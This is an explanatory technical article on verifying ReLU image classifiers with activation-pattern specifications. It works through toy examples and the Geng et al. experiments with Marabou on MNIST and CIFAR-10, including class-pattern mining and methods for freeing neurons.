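Even then, the proof covers only the network's answers. We can conclude that the new image really is a "1" only if we assume that the training label was correct and that the true label stays the same across both balls. No verifier can check these assumptions, because they are about handwriting.

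## Which inputs share an activation pattern?

L∞ balls around training images miss new images because similar images can be far apart in L∞ distance. An activation pattern instead groups images that turn the same neurons on and off, however much their pixels differ. Before using a pattern as a specification, we need to know which inputs it covers, and that depends on how many neurons it fixes.

### Full and partial patterns

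An activation pattern marks each neuron as 1 (active), 0 (inactive) or * (either). An input follows the pattern if it puts every neuron marked 1 or 0 in that state, and the pattern region is the set of all inputs that follow the pattern. A full pattern has no *, so each input follows exactly one full pattern. Patterns with at least one * are called partial. A network with N neurons has 2ᴺ conceivable full patterns, or 3ᴺ patterns including partial ones.

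One pattern is finer than another if it fixes the same neurons in the same states and at least one more. For example, (1, 0, 1) is finer than (1, 0, *), and both are finer than (*, *, *), which every input follows. The finer pattern's region lies inside the coarser one's, so a proof about the coarser pattern also holds for the finer one. Geng and colleagues use the symbol ≤ for this ordering in both their 2023 paper and the follow-up, but in opposite directions.

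A network with three neurons is enough to see most of what follows. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and its neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The network outputs A if the score h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.1 is positive, and B otherwise. Three neurons allow eight full patterns, but x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive, so two never occur. Two more occur only on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, which has no area. The remaining four divide the square into regions of area 0.25 each.

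| Full pattern | Inputs that follow it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ + 0.1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.4 |
| (0, 1, 0) | x₁ < x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | x₁ < x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.4 |

According to *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025), the regions of the full patterns in larger networks also divide the whole input space without overlapping, and some may be empty.

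### Why a full pattern gives a convex region

Each region in the table has straight edges and a single linear formula for the score. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that the regions are convex in general by working through the layers in order. The sums in the first layer are linear in the input, so fixing the state of one first-layer neuron imposes one linear inequality. Once all their states are fixed, each of these neurons outputs either its sum or zero, so the sums in the second layer are also linear in the input. Fixing the states of the second-layer neurons therefore adds more linear inequalities. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the output.

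The inputs that share a full activation pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat faces that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Within this region, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) compare a pattern to a path through an ordinary computer program, because each neuron acts like an if-statement and inputs with the same full pattern take the same branch at every neuron.

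Inputs with the same activation pattern can get different labels. The points (0.45, 0.48) and (0.2, 0.7) both have the pattern (0, 1, 0), but the first scores 0.04 and the second −0.9, so the network labels the first A and the second B. A full pattern therefore needs a proof before it can serve as a specification. The proof is easy because the gap between any two of the network's scores is linear on the polytope, so a standard method called linear programming can find its smallest value without case splits.

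Many papers call these polytopes "linear regions", which is slightly inaccurate. A linear region is a connected region on which the network computes one linear function, and Hanin and Rolnick point out that it can contain inputs with several activation patterns. For example, if every neuron in some layer is inactive, the output no longer depends on the earlier layers, so patterns that differ only in those earlier layers all give the same constant output. A linear region made up of several polytopes may not be convex.

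### How many patterns occur

Hanin and Rolnick also asked how many of the 2ᴺ full patterns a typical network uses. For a network with N neurons, n inputs and random weights, they prove that the average number of patterns per unit volume of input space is at most (TN)ⁿ/n! when N is at least n. The constant T depends on how steeply the neurons' sums change and how widely their biases vary, but the formula does not include the network's depth. A heuristic estimate for the entire input space is about Nⁿ/n! patterns when N is much larger than n.

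The reason is easiest to see with a single input, whose possible values form a line. The pattern changes along this line only where some neuron's sum crosses zero. A sum is unlikely to cross zero many times when its slopes are moderate and its constant is random, so each neuron adds about one change of pattern and the line passes through roughly N patterns.

Hanin and Rolnick checked this on networks with 96 neurons in three layers of 32. With two input variables, the formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 patterns, far fewer than the 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) possible on/off combinations of the neurons. The networks had about 4,608 patterns before training. Training them to memorise random labels, which should favour a more complicated function, raised the number by only a small factor. In networks of the same size trained on MNIST, lines through the image space crossed about 96 regions. These experiments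 matter because the theorem does not guarantee that T stays small during training.

How far the number of patterns falls below 2ᴺ depends on the number of inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons and five inputs, so the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ patterns, out of 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable ones. For an MNIST network with 784 inputs and 1,024 neurons, the formula gives about 10⁴³⁰, which is uninformative because only 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, patterns are conceivable. If those 1,024 neurons formed a single layer with random weights, nearly every conceivable pattern would occur somewhere in the unbounded input space. "Surprisingly few" fairly describes the patterns in networks with few inputs, or in thin slices through the space of images, but the result does not extend to that whole space.

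Real images occupy only a small part of the input space. Suppose that digits vary in ten independent ways. If they formed a flat ten-dimensional slice, 1,024 neurons would give about 3.5 × 10²³ patterns. Real images do not form a flat slice, so this is only a rough guess at the scale, but it is vastly more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST. We might therefore expect almost every image to have a full pattern of its own.

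He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, found that images rarely share a full activation pattern in a range of well-trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They counted the distinct patterns m among n images and computed (n − m)/n, which is zero if no two images share a pattern. The figure was close to zero for most of these networks, but near 1 for very narrow networks on MNIST. Theory does not yet explain these numbers well. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, note that existing results predict few occupied patterns only under particular assumptions about the data and training, and call the general case a major open problem.

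He and colleagues also found that random inputs shared patterns much more often, with a figure above 0.8. They suggest that training shrinks the regions near the data and leaves distant ones large. But the random points may share patterns partly because they are closer together than the data. They came from a ball of radius 1 around the origin, and if the radius is an L2 distance, an image with just two fully white pixels lies outside the ball.

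Full patterns are thus too specific to describe a class. A specification made from them would have roughly one region per training image, and a new image would probably fall outside every region. But images of the same class tend to have similar patterns. He et al. classified MNIST images using only their activation patterns, by comparing each pattern with its nearest neighbours, with accuracies between 98.6% and 99.5% on five kinds of network. If most neurons have the same state across a class, a specification can fix the states of those neurons and leave the others unconstrained.

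### What happens when we free neurons

Freeing a neuron joins the regions on either side of its boundary. In the three-neuron network, (1, 0, *) joins the first two quarters of the table into the triangle below the diagonal, with area 0.5. The score has a different formula in each half of the triangle. In general, a pattern with m free neurons covers the union of up to 2ᵐ polytopes. The formulas on some of these polytopes may differ very little, since *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that trained networks compute similar functions on many of their linear regions.

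The union can also contain combinations of states that no training example produced. In a small experiment by Geng and colleagues with six neurons and 20 points in the plane, the ten points of one class had three different full patterns. These differed only in the first and last neurons, so the class pattern left those two free. Two free neurons allow four combinations, one of which did not occur in the data. Any proof about the class pattern must also cover that fourth combination if any input produces it.

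The triangle (1, 0, *) is convex. So is every pattern region in a network with one hidden layer, because each fixed neuron contributes one linear inequality, regardless of which other neurons are active. More generally, Gopinath and colleagues prove that a pattern region is convex if, for each neuron the pattern fixes, it also fixes every neuron that feeds into that one, directly or through other neurons.

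Without that condition, the region can even consist of separate pieces. Suppose we add a second-layer neuron k = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 0.5) to the example. Since h₁ + h₂ = |x₁ − x₂|, k is active whenever the two inputs differ by more than 0.5. A pattern that fixes only k as active covers two triangles in opposite corners of the square. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both follow it, but (0.5, 0.5), halfway between them, does not. If we also fix h₁ as active and h₂ as inactive, only the triangle near (1, 0) remains, which is convex.

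Non-convex regions could suit images well. A convex region that contains two "1"s written in different places must also contain their average, a picture with two faint strokes, whereas a non-convex region can exclude it. Gopinath and colleagues therefore also study patterns that fix neurons only in one later layer, where they hope the network has already extracted meaningful features. Such a pattern defines a region that is convex in that layer's values but generally not in pixel values. They warn that a layer too close to the output may group together all inputs that the network gives the same label, so the pattern would provide no information beyond that label.

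### How a verifier encodes a pattern

For a verifier such as Marabou, each ReLU with sum z and output y allows two cases:

- active: y = z and z ≥ 0;
- inactive: y = 0 and z ≤ 0.

If the pattern fixes a neuron as active or inactive, the verifier replaces its ReLU with the matching linear equation and a sign constraint. Only the free neurons can still need case splits. In the slides for their talk, Geng and colleagues show a query that fixes one neuron as active and another as inactive, and requires the wrong label to score higher. If the verifier proves that no input satisfies all the constraints, every input that follows the pattern gets the right label.

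A neuron is active when z > 0, but Marabou uses z ≥ 0, which adds some boundary points to the region. This is harmless because a proof for the larger region also covers the original one.

Branch and bound makes the same replacement at each split, as *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes for its own verifier. Giving a verifier a pattern is therefore like starting its search partway down one branch of the tree. However, branch and bound must eventually deal with the other branches, which a pattern specification does not cover.

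This can remove much of the work. In the follow-up paper, Geng and colleagues report class patterns for three digits that fix between 712 and 751 of the 1,024 neurons in an MNIST network. At most 312 neurons remain free, so the number of conceivable cases falls from 2¹⁰²⁴ to at most 2³¹². The verifier may need to split on even fewer neurons, because fixing some can determine the states of others. However, 2³¹² cases are still far too many to check one by one, so the verifier still needs good bounds. These may be hard to get, because a pattern alone allows each pixel to range from 0 to 1, whereas a small ball confines it to a narrow interval.

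### A ball and a pattern on the same network

We can compare the two kinds of specification on the three-neuron network. Take two training points labelled A, (0.6, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.2). Both have x₁ > x₂ and coordinates that add to 0.9, so both have the full pattern (1, 0, 0). In the region with this pattern, the score is x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, which is always above 0.1. This proves the label A for the whole region, which has an area of 0.25.

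An L∞ ball around (0.6, 0.3) is a square. As its radius r grows, the network's label first changes from A at the upper-left corner, (0.6 − r, 0.3 + r), where x₂ exceeds x₁ by the most. The corner's coordinates still add up to 0.9, so h₃ is inactive. Once the corner crosses the diagonal, h₁ is also inactive and h₂ equals 2r − 0.3. The score is therefore −2(2r − 0.3) + 0.1 = 0.7 − 4r, which reaches zero at r = 0.175. The largest ball labelled A throughout has a radius just under this and an area of about 0.12.

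Now take the test point (0.9, 0.2). It lies 0.3 from (0.6, 0.3), well outside the ball. It also fails to follow (1, 0, 0), because its coordinates add up to 1.1 and h₃ is active. But it does follow (1, 0, *), and we can prove the label A for that whole pattern:

1. Fixing h₁ as active and h₂ as inactive makes h₁ positive and h₂ equal to zero.
2. The free neuron h₃ cannot output a negative number, whatever its state.
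3. The score is therefore h₁ + 0.5h₃ + 0.1, which is greater than 0.1.

The proof needed no case split because the lower bound of zero on h₃ was enough. It covers half the square, about four times the area of the ball.

This comparison somewhat understates what balls can cover, because it uses only one of the two training points. By the same calculation, the ball around (0.7, 0.2) can have any radius below 0.275. It contains the test point and all of the first ball, and the part inside the unit square has an area of about 0.26, slightly more than the region of (1, 0, 0). The coarser pattern still covers inputs that neither ball contains, such as (0.9, 0.8). Conversely, (0.43, 0.47) lies in both balls and gets the label A, but it is above the diagonal, so it does not follow (1, 0, *).

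The training points also gave us no reason to free h₃, which is inactive on both. A pattern built from everything they have in common would be (1, 0, 0), which excludes the test point. We freed h₃ because the proof doesn't depend on whether it is active. The condition on h₂ is also unnecessary because x₁ > x₂ already makes h₂ inactive, so (1, *, *) describes the same inputs with only one fixed neuron.

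## How are patterns for a whole class mined and verified?

An MNIST network with 1,024 neurons is too large for anyone to choose which neurons to fix by looking at the formula for the score, as we did for the three-neuron network, so Geng and colleagues use the training data. For each digit, a program counts how often each neuron is active on that digit's training images, then fixes the neurons that are in the same state, active or inactive, on nearly all of them. Geng and colleagues then use Marabou to try to prove that every input that follows this class pattern gets the digit's label. In their 2023 paper, the proof succeeds for the digit 1, but the results for the digit 9 include a counterexample. Gopinath and colleagues had already mined patterns from trained networks in 2019, with a tool called Prophecy.

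### The mining rule

Let S be the set of training examples with a given label, and let cₖ be the number of them on which neuron k is active. The program runs every example through the network once, records cₖ for each neuron and applies a threshold δ:

- if cₖ/|S| ≥ δ, it fixes neuron k as active;
- if cₖ/|S| ≤ 1 − δ, it fixes neuron k as inactive;
- otherwise, it leaves neuron k free.

The threshold has to be above 0.5, because at 0.5 a neuron that is active on exactly half the examples would count as both active and inactive. Mining takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the training data and no calls to a verifier.

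A lower δ fixes more neurons, so the pattern becomes finer and its region contains fewer inputs. Geng and colleagues call δ the "relaxing factor" and describe lowering it as relaxing the pattern. This is easy to misread, because a lower δ relaxes only the agreement required to fix a neuron.

Their six-neuron network shows the effect. Of the ten training points in one class, seven have the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0), two have (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and one has (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). With δ = 1, the class pattern is (\*, 1, 0, 0, 1, \*), which leaves the first and last neurons free, and all ten points follow it. (The paper swaps the fourth and fifth states, which must be a slip, since all ten points have 0 then 1 there.) With δ = 0.9, the rule also fixes the last neuron, which is inactive on nine of the ten points, and nine points follow the pattern. With δ = 0.8, it also fixes the first neuron, which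 is active on eight points, and only seven points follow the pattern.

So at δ = 0.8 only 70% of the examples follow the pattern. The threshold applies to each neuron separately, and an example fails to follow the pattern if it disagrees on even one fixed neuron. This can exclude every example. Suppose a class has 100 examples, the network has 100 neurons, and each example disagrees with the other 99 on one neuron, a different neuron for each example. Every neuron then passes the test at δ = 0.99, but no example follows the pattern.

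The paper's formal definition differs from its mining rule. The definition requires at least a share δ of the class to follow a δ-relaxed pattern. Geng and colleagues say in a footnote that their algorithm is approximate, and on MNIST the approximation is rough. In the follow-up paper, they report that patterns mined at δ = 0.99 contain 79.5% of the training images of 0, 75.0% of those of 1 and 77.5% of those of 4, all below the 99% that the definition requires.

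Even so, these shares are remarkably high. The pattern for the digit 1 fixes 745 neurons. If each neuron differed from its fixed state on 1% of the images, independently of the others, the share of images that follow the pattern would be 0.99⁷⁴⁵, or less than one in a thousand. Most of the fixed neurons must therefore differ much less often than δ allows, or the differences must cluster in the same few unusual images. The mining rule does not guarantee this regularity, and without it the patterns would cover too few images to be useful.

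### How many test images follow their class pattern

A useful class pattern should contain most new images of its digit and few images of other digits. Geng and colleagues counted both on the 10,000 MNIST test images, for four values of δ. Adding up their counts over the ten digits gives the following totals.

| δ | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Lowest coverage of any digit | Highest coverage of any digit | Matches with another digit's pattern |
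|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 (97%) | 96% (digit 9) | 99% (digit 1) | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 (78%) | 71% (digit 8) | 84% (digit 1) | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 (29%) | 20% (digit 8) | 40% (digit 1) | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 (8%) | 3% (digit 5) | 14% (digit 7) | 0 |

Lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.95 drops nearly half of all test images from coverage and removes only 23 wrong matches, so 0.99 looks like the best of these four values. At δ = 1, every training image follows its class pattern by construction, but 3% of the test images do not, because each differs on at least one neuron that had the same state for every training image of its class.

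Geng and colleagues argue that some of the wrong matches may be due to labeling errors in the dataset, citing images whose labels also look wrong to a person.

The figure in Geng and colleagues' abstract, "still recalling 84% of the data on MNIST", is for the digit 1 alone, where 959 of 1,135 test images follow the pattern mined at δ = 0.99. The figure for all ten digits is 78%. The digit 1 is probably the easiest case, since its images lie much closer together in L2 distance than those of any other digit.

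The coverage is uncertain even for the digit 1. The follow-up applies the same mining rule with δ = 0.99 to an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, one of the two networks used in 2023. Its patterns cover 70.1% of test images for the digit 1, 71.5% for 0 and 75.2% for 4, whereas the counts from 2023 give 84.5%, 79.1% and 78.0%. The mining rule involves no randomness, so the same network and training data should produce the same coverage. The 2023 paper does not specify which of its two networks the counts describe, so a different network might explain the gap. Both sets of figures are far above the zero coverage that norm balls of radius 0.2 achieve.

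### Three properties to prove

These counts show which images follow a pattern, but not how the network classifies the rest of the region. Geng and colleagues define three properties that a verifier can check. As before, Rᵢ is the pattern region of class i, and Fᵢ is the network's score for label i.

**Pattern robustness.** Every input that follows the class pattern gets the class's label:

for every x in Rᵢ, and every label j ≠ i: Fᵢ(x) > Fⱼ(x).

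**Augmented robustness.** The same holds inside a norm ball around a reference input x that the network labels i:

for every x′ in Rᵢ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and every label j ≠ i: Fᵢ(x′) > Fⱼ(x′).

**Non-ambiguity.** No input follows the patterns of two classes:

for every i ≠ j: Rᵢ ∩ Rⱼ = ∅.

Pattern robustness is the strongest of these and the only one that makes the pattern a specification by itself. If it holds for a class, augmented robustness holds for that class at every reference input and every ε. If it holds for two classes, their regions cannot overlap, because the network gives each input only one label. Geng and colleagues call non-ambiguity a sanity check. Non-ambiguity alone gives no guarantee about labels, since two separate regions could both contain misclassified inputs.

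The formula for augmented robustness does not require the reference input to follow the pattern. If it does not, the region excludes the reference input itself. If no input in the ball follows the pattern, the region is empty and the property holds vacuously. A proof is therefore more informative if the reference input follows the pattern, but the paper does not report whether its reference images do.

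Non-ambiguity is often trivial to prove. If one pattern fixes a neuron as active and another fixes the same neuron as inactive, no input can follow both. (The paper mistakenly states that the property fails in this case.) Otherwise, the verifier must search for an input that satisfies both sets of constraints.

The paper's appendix has a network with two inputs and three neurons, which is small enough that this search can be done by hand. The first neuron's sum is 0.1x₀ − 0.6x₁, and the third's is 4.2x₀ − 4.2x₁. The pattern for class 1 requires only that the first neuron be active, and the pattern for class 0 requires only that the third be inactive. An input that follows both patterns must therefore satisfy x₀ > 6x₁ and x₀ ≤ x₁. This is impossible when x₀ and x₁ are both between 0 and 0.3, so the patterns are unambiguous in that part of the input space.

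Marabou adds boundary points to a pattern region, so here it would accept (0, 0) as an overlap, which is a false counterexample.

### The whole-space proof for the digit 1

Geng and colleagues tested these properties with Marabou on networks from the 2021 verification competition. The two MNIST networks have four and six layers of 256 neurons, or 1,024 and 1,536 neurons in total. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 has 2,568 neurons. Runs timed out after 10 minutes for MNIST and 30 minutes for CIFAR-10.

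The main experiment uses the earlier image of a "1", which has an adversarial example at distance 0.2. The table groups the nine wrong labels by outcome, and its first row repeats the earlier result for the plain ball.

| Region | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.2 | none | 0, 2, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 |
| Same ball, inside the pattern for δ = 1 | 3, 6 | 0, 2, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 7 |
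| Same ball, inside the pattern for δ = 0.99 | all nine | none | none |
| Pattern for δ = 0.99, with ε = 1 | all nine | none | none |

A ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, so the last row establishes pattern robustness for the digit 1 over the entire input space.

The verifier could not settle six of the nine labels within a small ball, but it settled all nine for every image that follows the pattern. The pattern covers 959 of the test images of a "1", leaving out 176, and covers no test image of any other digit. Geng and colleagues say it is, to some extent, a reasonable machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in MNIST.

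The pattern for δ = 1 contains 99% of the test images of a "1", but it is too coarse to verify, as Marabou found a counterexample with label 9 inside it. This input also lies in the plain ball, where the search for a 9 had timed out, so a timeout does not rule out a counterexample. The pattern narrowed the search enough for Marabou to find this one.

### A counterexample for the digit 9

Geng and colleagues report the whole-space proof only for the digit 1, both in the 2023 paper and in their slides. The proof therefore covers 959 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, or just under 10%. The 78% in the coverage table is for mined patterns, most of which they did not verify over the whole space in that paper.

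In a separate experiment on augmented robustness, Marabou searched the inputs to the four-layer network that follow the pattern for the digit 9 at δ = 0.99 and lie within a radius of 0.3 of an image of a 9. It found one for which the network does not score 9 above 4. This input is also a counterexample for the whole pattern region, so pattern robustness cannot be proved for the digit 9 on this network at this δ. The paper does not draw this conclusion, but it follows directly from the definitions.

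A finer pattern might exclude the counterexample, but at δ = 0.95, the next value Geng and colleagues tried, only 27% of the test images of a 9 follow the pattern. The 2023 experiments neither prove nor refute pattern robustness for the remaining eight digits at δ = 0.99.

### Do the patterns of different digits overlap?

With δ = 1, every pair of digits fails the non-ambiguity test, because Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both patterns in any pair. The network cannot give such an input two labels, so at least one pattern in each pair must violate pattern robustness. At most one of the ten patterns for δ = 1 could therefore pass a whole-space proof. It cannot be the pattern for the digit 1, which already has counterexamples.

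The patterns overlap because they fix nearly the same neurons. For each digit, some other digit's pattern fixes at least 93% of the same neurons when δ = 1. These shared neurons must have the same states in both patterns, or no input could follow both. Most neurons that have the same state for every training image of a digit probably rarely change state for any digit, so they do little to distinguish digits.

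With δ = 0.99, Geng and colleagues proved non-ambiguity for all 45 pairs of digits, partly from neurons with opposite states and partly with Marabou. The lower threshold adds neurons that don't have the same state for every input in a class, and some of these separate the digits. For each digit, the largest share of fixed neurons in common with any other digit falls to between 83% and 91%.

Assuming that the proof and the coverage table concern the same network, no image can follow two of the patterns counted in the table. The 24 wrong matches at δ = 0.99 are therefore 24 different images, and none of them follows the pattern of its own digit. The ten patterns sort 7,839 test images into separate groups, and the group matches the dataset's label for 99.7% of them. The other 2,161 test images follow none of the patterns.

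A lack of overlap with other patterns is not enough to verify a pattern. The pattern for the digit 9 overlaps with no other, yet its region contains an input that the network does not label 9.

### Adding a ball to the pattern

Augmented robustness is a fallback for patterns that are too coarse to verify alone. To test it on MNIST, Geng and colleagues used the competition's reference images whose plain norm balls were known to contain a counterexample. There were seven such images, six for the four-layer network and one for the six-layer network. Each image has nine wrong labels, which gives 63 queries per setting.

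| Radius of the ball and δ of the pattern | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, δ = 1 | 33 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.05, δ = 0.99 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3, δ = 0.99 | 57 | 1 | 5 |

At radius 0.3, six of the seven images passed against all nine wrong labels. The seventh, the 9 with the counterexample, also had all five timeouts. On the image for the six-layer network, Marabou timed out on all nine labels at δ = 1 and radius 0.05, but with the finer pattern at δ = 0.99 it proved all nine at radius 0.3.

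The original counterexamples are still in the balls, and the network still misclassifies them, but they lie outside the pattern, so the new specification doesn't cover them.

Results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. No usable pattern exists there for δ = 1, so Geng and colleagues tried 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. They again used seven reference images known not to be robust. The table shows how many of these images Marabou verified.

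| Radius of the ball | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The entry for radius 0.024 with δ = 0.95 should be four images, not two. Marabou timed out on two images at that radius but proved the property for both at radius 0.12 with the same pattern, and the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. The failures in the bottom right corner are real, because Marabou found a counterexample for all four images it had not verified. One image, which the network assigns label 1, had a counterexample in all nine settings.

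The property on CIFAR-10 is also much weaker than the one on MNIST. Geng and colleagues followed a problem set from the competition and tested each image against only one wrong label, the next in numerical order. For an image with label 8, a proof shows that label 9 never scores higher than label 8 inside the region. Any of the other eight wrong labels could still score higher, so the proof does not show that the network's answer stays the same.

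The abstract's claim of a bound "10 times larger" on CIFAR-10 is based on the three images proved at radius 0.12, compared with a competition radius of 0.012. This comparison does not account for how much of each ball the pattern excludes, which could be nearly all of it because δ = 0.90 gives a very fine pattern. On MNIST, only 8% of test images follow their class pattern at that threshold, and the paper gives no coverage figures for CIFAR-10.

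## How few neurons does a verified pattern need?

The mining rule fixes a neuron when the training images of a class agree on its state, even if the proof does not need it. In the three-neuron network, we could see from the formula for the score that the proof did not need h₃, and freeing it doubled the area of the region. Geng and colleagues automate this step in their follow-up paper. They start from a mined pattern that passes verification and look for neurons they can free without losing the proof. For the digit 0 on MNIST, they free 271 of the 751 fixed neurons, and the resulting pattern covers 99% of the test images of 0.

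### Minimal patterns

A verified pattern is minimal if every strictly coarser pattern fails verification. Freeing any of its fixed neurons, alone or in a group, would then allow a counterexample.

Testing the fixed neurons one at a time is enough to establish this, because verification is monotone, meaning that a proof about a pattern also holds for every finer pattern. So if freeing one neuron lets in a counterexample, freeing others as well cannot remove it.

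A minimal pattern is not always the smallest one. Suppose that fixing neuron a is enough for a proof, and so is fixing both b and c, but fixing only b or only c is not. Both patterns are minimal, although one fixes twice as many neurons as the other. The published paper accepts any minimal pattern. In a preprint of the same paper, Geng and colleagues asked for the pattern with the fewest fixed neurons and gave an exhaustive search called Refine, which tries every pattern with one fixed neuron, then every pattern with two, and so on. With 751 neurons to choose from, that could take about 2⁷⁵¹ verifier calls.

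### Freeing one neuron at a time

The published paper's most careful method, Coarsen, first checks that the mined pattern passes verification, and stops if it does not. It then makes one pass through the fixed neurons, freeing each in turn, calling the verifier, and fixing the neuron again if the proof fails.

Take the pattern (1, 0, 0) from the three-neuron network, where the score for label A is h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.1. If Coarsen tries the neurons in order, it makes three calls:

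1. It frees h₁, which gives (\*, 0, 0). With h₂ at zero the score is at least 0.1, so the proof succeeds and h₁ stays free.
2. It frees h₂, which gives (\*, \*, 0). This region contains the point (0, 1), whose score is −1.9, so Coarsen fixes h₂ again.
3. It frees h₃, which gives (\*, 0, \*). The score is still at least 0.1, so h₃ stays free.

If Coarsen tries freeing h₂ first, it ends with a different pattern. Freeing h₂ gives (1, \*, 0), which passes because an active h₁ already forces h₂ to be inactive. Freeing h₁ then fails on the same point (0, 1), but freeing h₃ succeeds, leaving (1, \*, \*).

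Both results are minimal, with one fixed neuron each. They cover nearly the same inputs, since (\*, 0, \*) contains the points with x₁ ≥ x₂ and (1, \*, \*) those with x₁ > x₂. In a large network, two minimal patterns for the same class could cover quite different inputs.

The guarantee of minimality assumes that every verifier call ends with a proof or a counterexample. In the experiments, Marabou had five minutes per query, and Coarsen kept a neuron fixed if time ran out, so some of those neurons might not be needed. Trying again later might have freed them, since a timeout, unlike a counterexample, can go away when the rest of the pattern changes. The pattern sizes that Geng and colleagues report for Coarsen are therefore upper limits on the sizes they would get by giving the verifier more time.

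### Freeing neurons in random groups

Coarsen needs one call for each fixed neuron, or 751 for the digit 0. At up to five minutes per call, this could take two and a half days. To reduce the number of calls, StochCoarsen frees a random group of neurons at once. If the coarser pattern passes, StochCoarsen continues from that pattern. Otherwise, it draws another group.

The number of verifier calls StochCoarsen needs grows with the size of the minimal pattern. Suppose the current pattern contains a minimal pattern with s fixed neurons, and StochCoarsen keeps each neuron fixed with probability θ. All s neurons stay fixed with probability θˢ, and the proof is then certain to succeed, by monotonicity. Geng and colleagues set θ = e^(−1/s), which makes this probability 1/e, so about one draw in 2.7 succeeds. Each success frees about 1/s of the unnecessary neurons. Freeing nearly all of them takes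 about s · ln N successes, where N is the number of neurons fixed at the start, so the total is about e · s · ln N verifier calls.

This formula gives fewer calls than Coarsen only when s is small. For the digit 0, N is 751 and Coarsen's minimal pattern has 480 neurons, so the formula gives about 8,600 calls, compared with Coarsen's 751. The formula gives fewer than 751 calls only if s is less than about 40.

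StochCoarsen made 33 calls for the digit 0 and stopped at 532 fixed neurons. That is too few calls to show that the pattern is minimal, because each of the 532 neurons would need its own counterexample, one that differs from the pattern only on that neuron, and 33 calls produce at most 33. StochCoarsen also needs to know s in advance. Geng and colleagues avoid this by adjusting θ during the search, so that the search frees more neurons after a success and fewer after a failure. In practice, StochCoarsen finds a fairly coarse verified pattern with about 4% of the calls.

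### Keeping the neurons that adversarial examples flip

OptAdvPrune uses adversarial attacks, which need much less computation than verifier calls. It attacks the training examples to produce misclassified inputs and compares each input's activation pattern with the class pattern. It keeps every fixed neuron whose state differs from the class pattern on at least one of these inputs, and frees the rest.

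In the three-neuron network, changing each coordinate of the training point (0.6, 0.3) by 0.18 gives (0.42, 0.48), which the network labels B. This point's activation pattern is (0, 1, 0), which differs from (1, 0, 0) on h₁ and h₂. At least one of these neurons must stay fixed to exclude the point, but we can't tell which from this example, so OptAdvPrune keeps both fixed. It frees h₃ and ends with (1, 0, \*), which passes verification but fixes one more neuron than necessary.

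An attack might also find (0.45, 0.56), which the network labels B and has the pattern (0, 1, 1). OptAdvPrune would then keep h₃ as well and free no neurons, although neither minimal pattern fixes h₃. Using more adversarial examples makes the resulting pattern more likely to pass verification, but also finer. If the pattern fails, OptAdvPrune can collect more adversarial examples and try again.

Geng and colleagues call the neurons that this method looks for "essential". The name is misleading, because under their formula a neuron is essential if at least one minimal pattern fixes it. Both h₁ and h₂ are essential in this sense, yet we can free either one as long as the other stays fixed.

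They also describe OptAdvPrune's result as an upper bound on the set of essential neurons. This would be true if the attacks found every kind of counterexample, but the attacks missed some. On MNIST, the 618 neurons OptAdvPrune kept for the digit 0 include only 445 of the 480 in Coarsen's pattern. When Marabou verifies OptAdvPrune's pattern, however, the pattern's size is an upper bound on the size of the smallest verified pattern.

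In the preprint, the neurons that remained fixed on MNIST were mostly in the last two of the network's four layers. Geng and colleagues connect this with the common belief that later layers represent more abstract features. Coarsen's patterns alone would be weak evidence for that belief, since which neurons remain fixed depends on the order of the search. But they report the same tendency for the methods based on adversarial examples and gradients, which do not depend on that order.

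### How much coverage improved

The smaller of the two main experiments uses a network with four layers of 32 neurons to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant. The larger uses the MNIST network, which has four layers of 256 neurons. The preprint gives δ as 0.95 for the tumour network and 0.99 for MNIST. The table shows the published figures for one class from each.

| Class | Method | Fixed neurons | Verifier calls | Test coverage |
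|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, label 0 | Mined pattern | 102 | 1 | 81% |
| | Coarsen | 31 | 102 | 95% |
| | StochCoarsen | 42 | 47 | 92% |
| | OptAdvPrune | 61 | 1 | 89% |
| MNIST, digit 0 | Mined pattern | 751 | 1 | 72% |
| | Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 99% |
| | StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93% |
| | OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81% |

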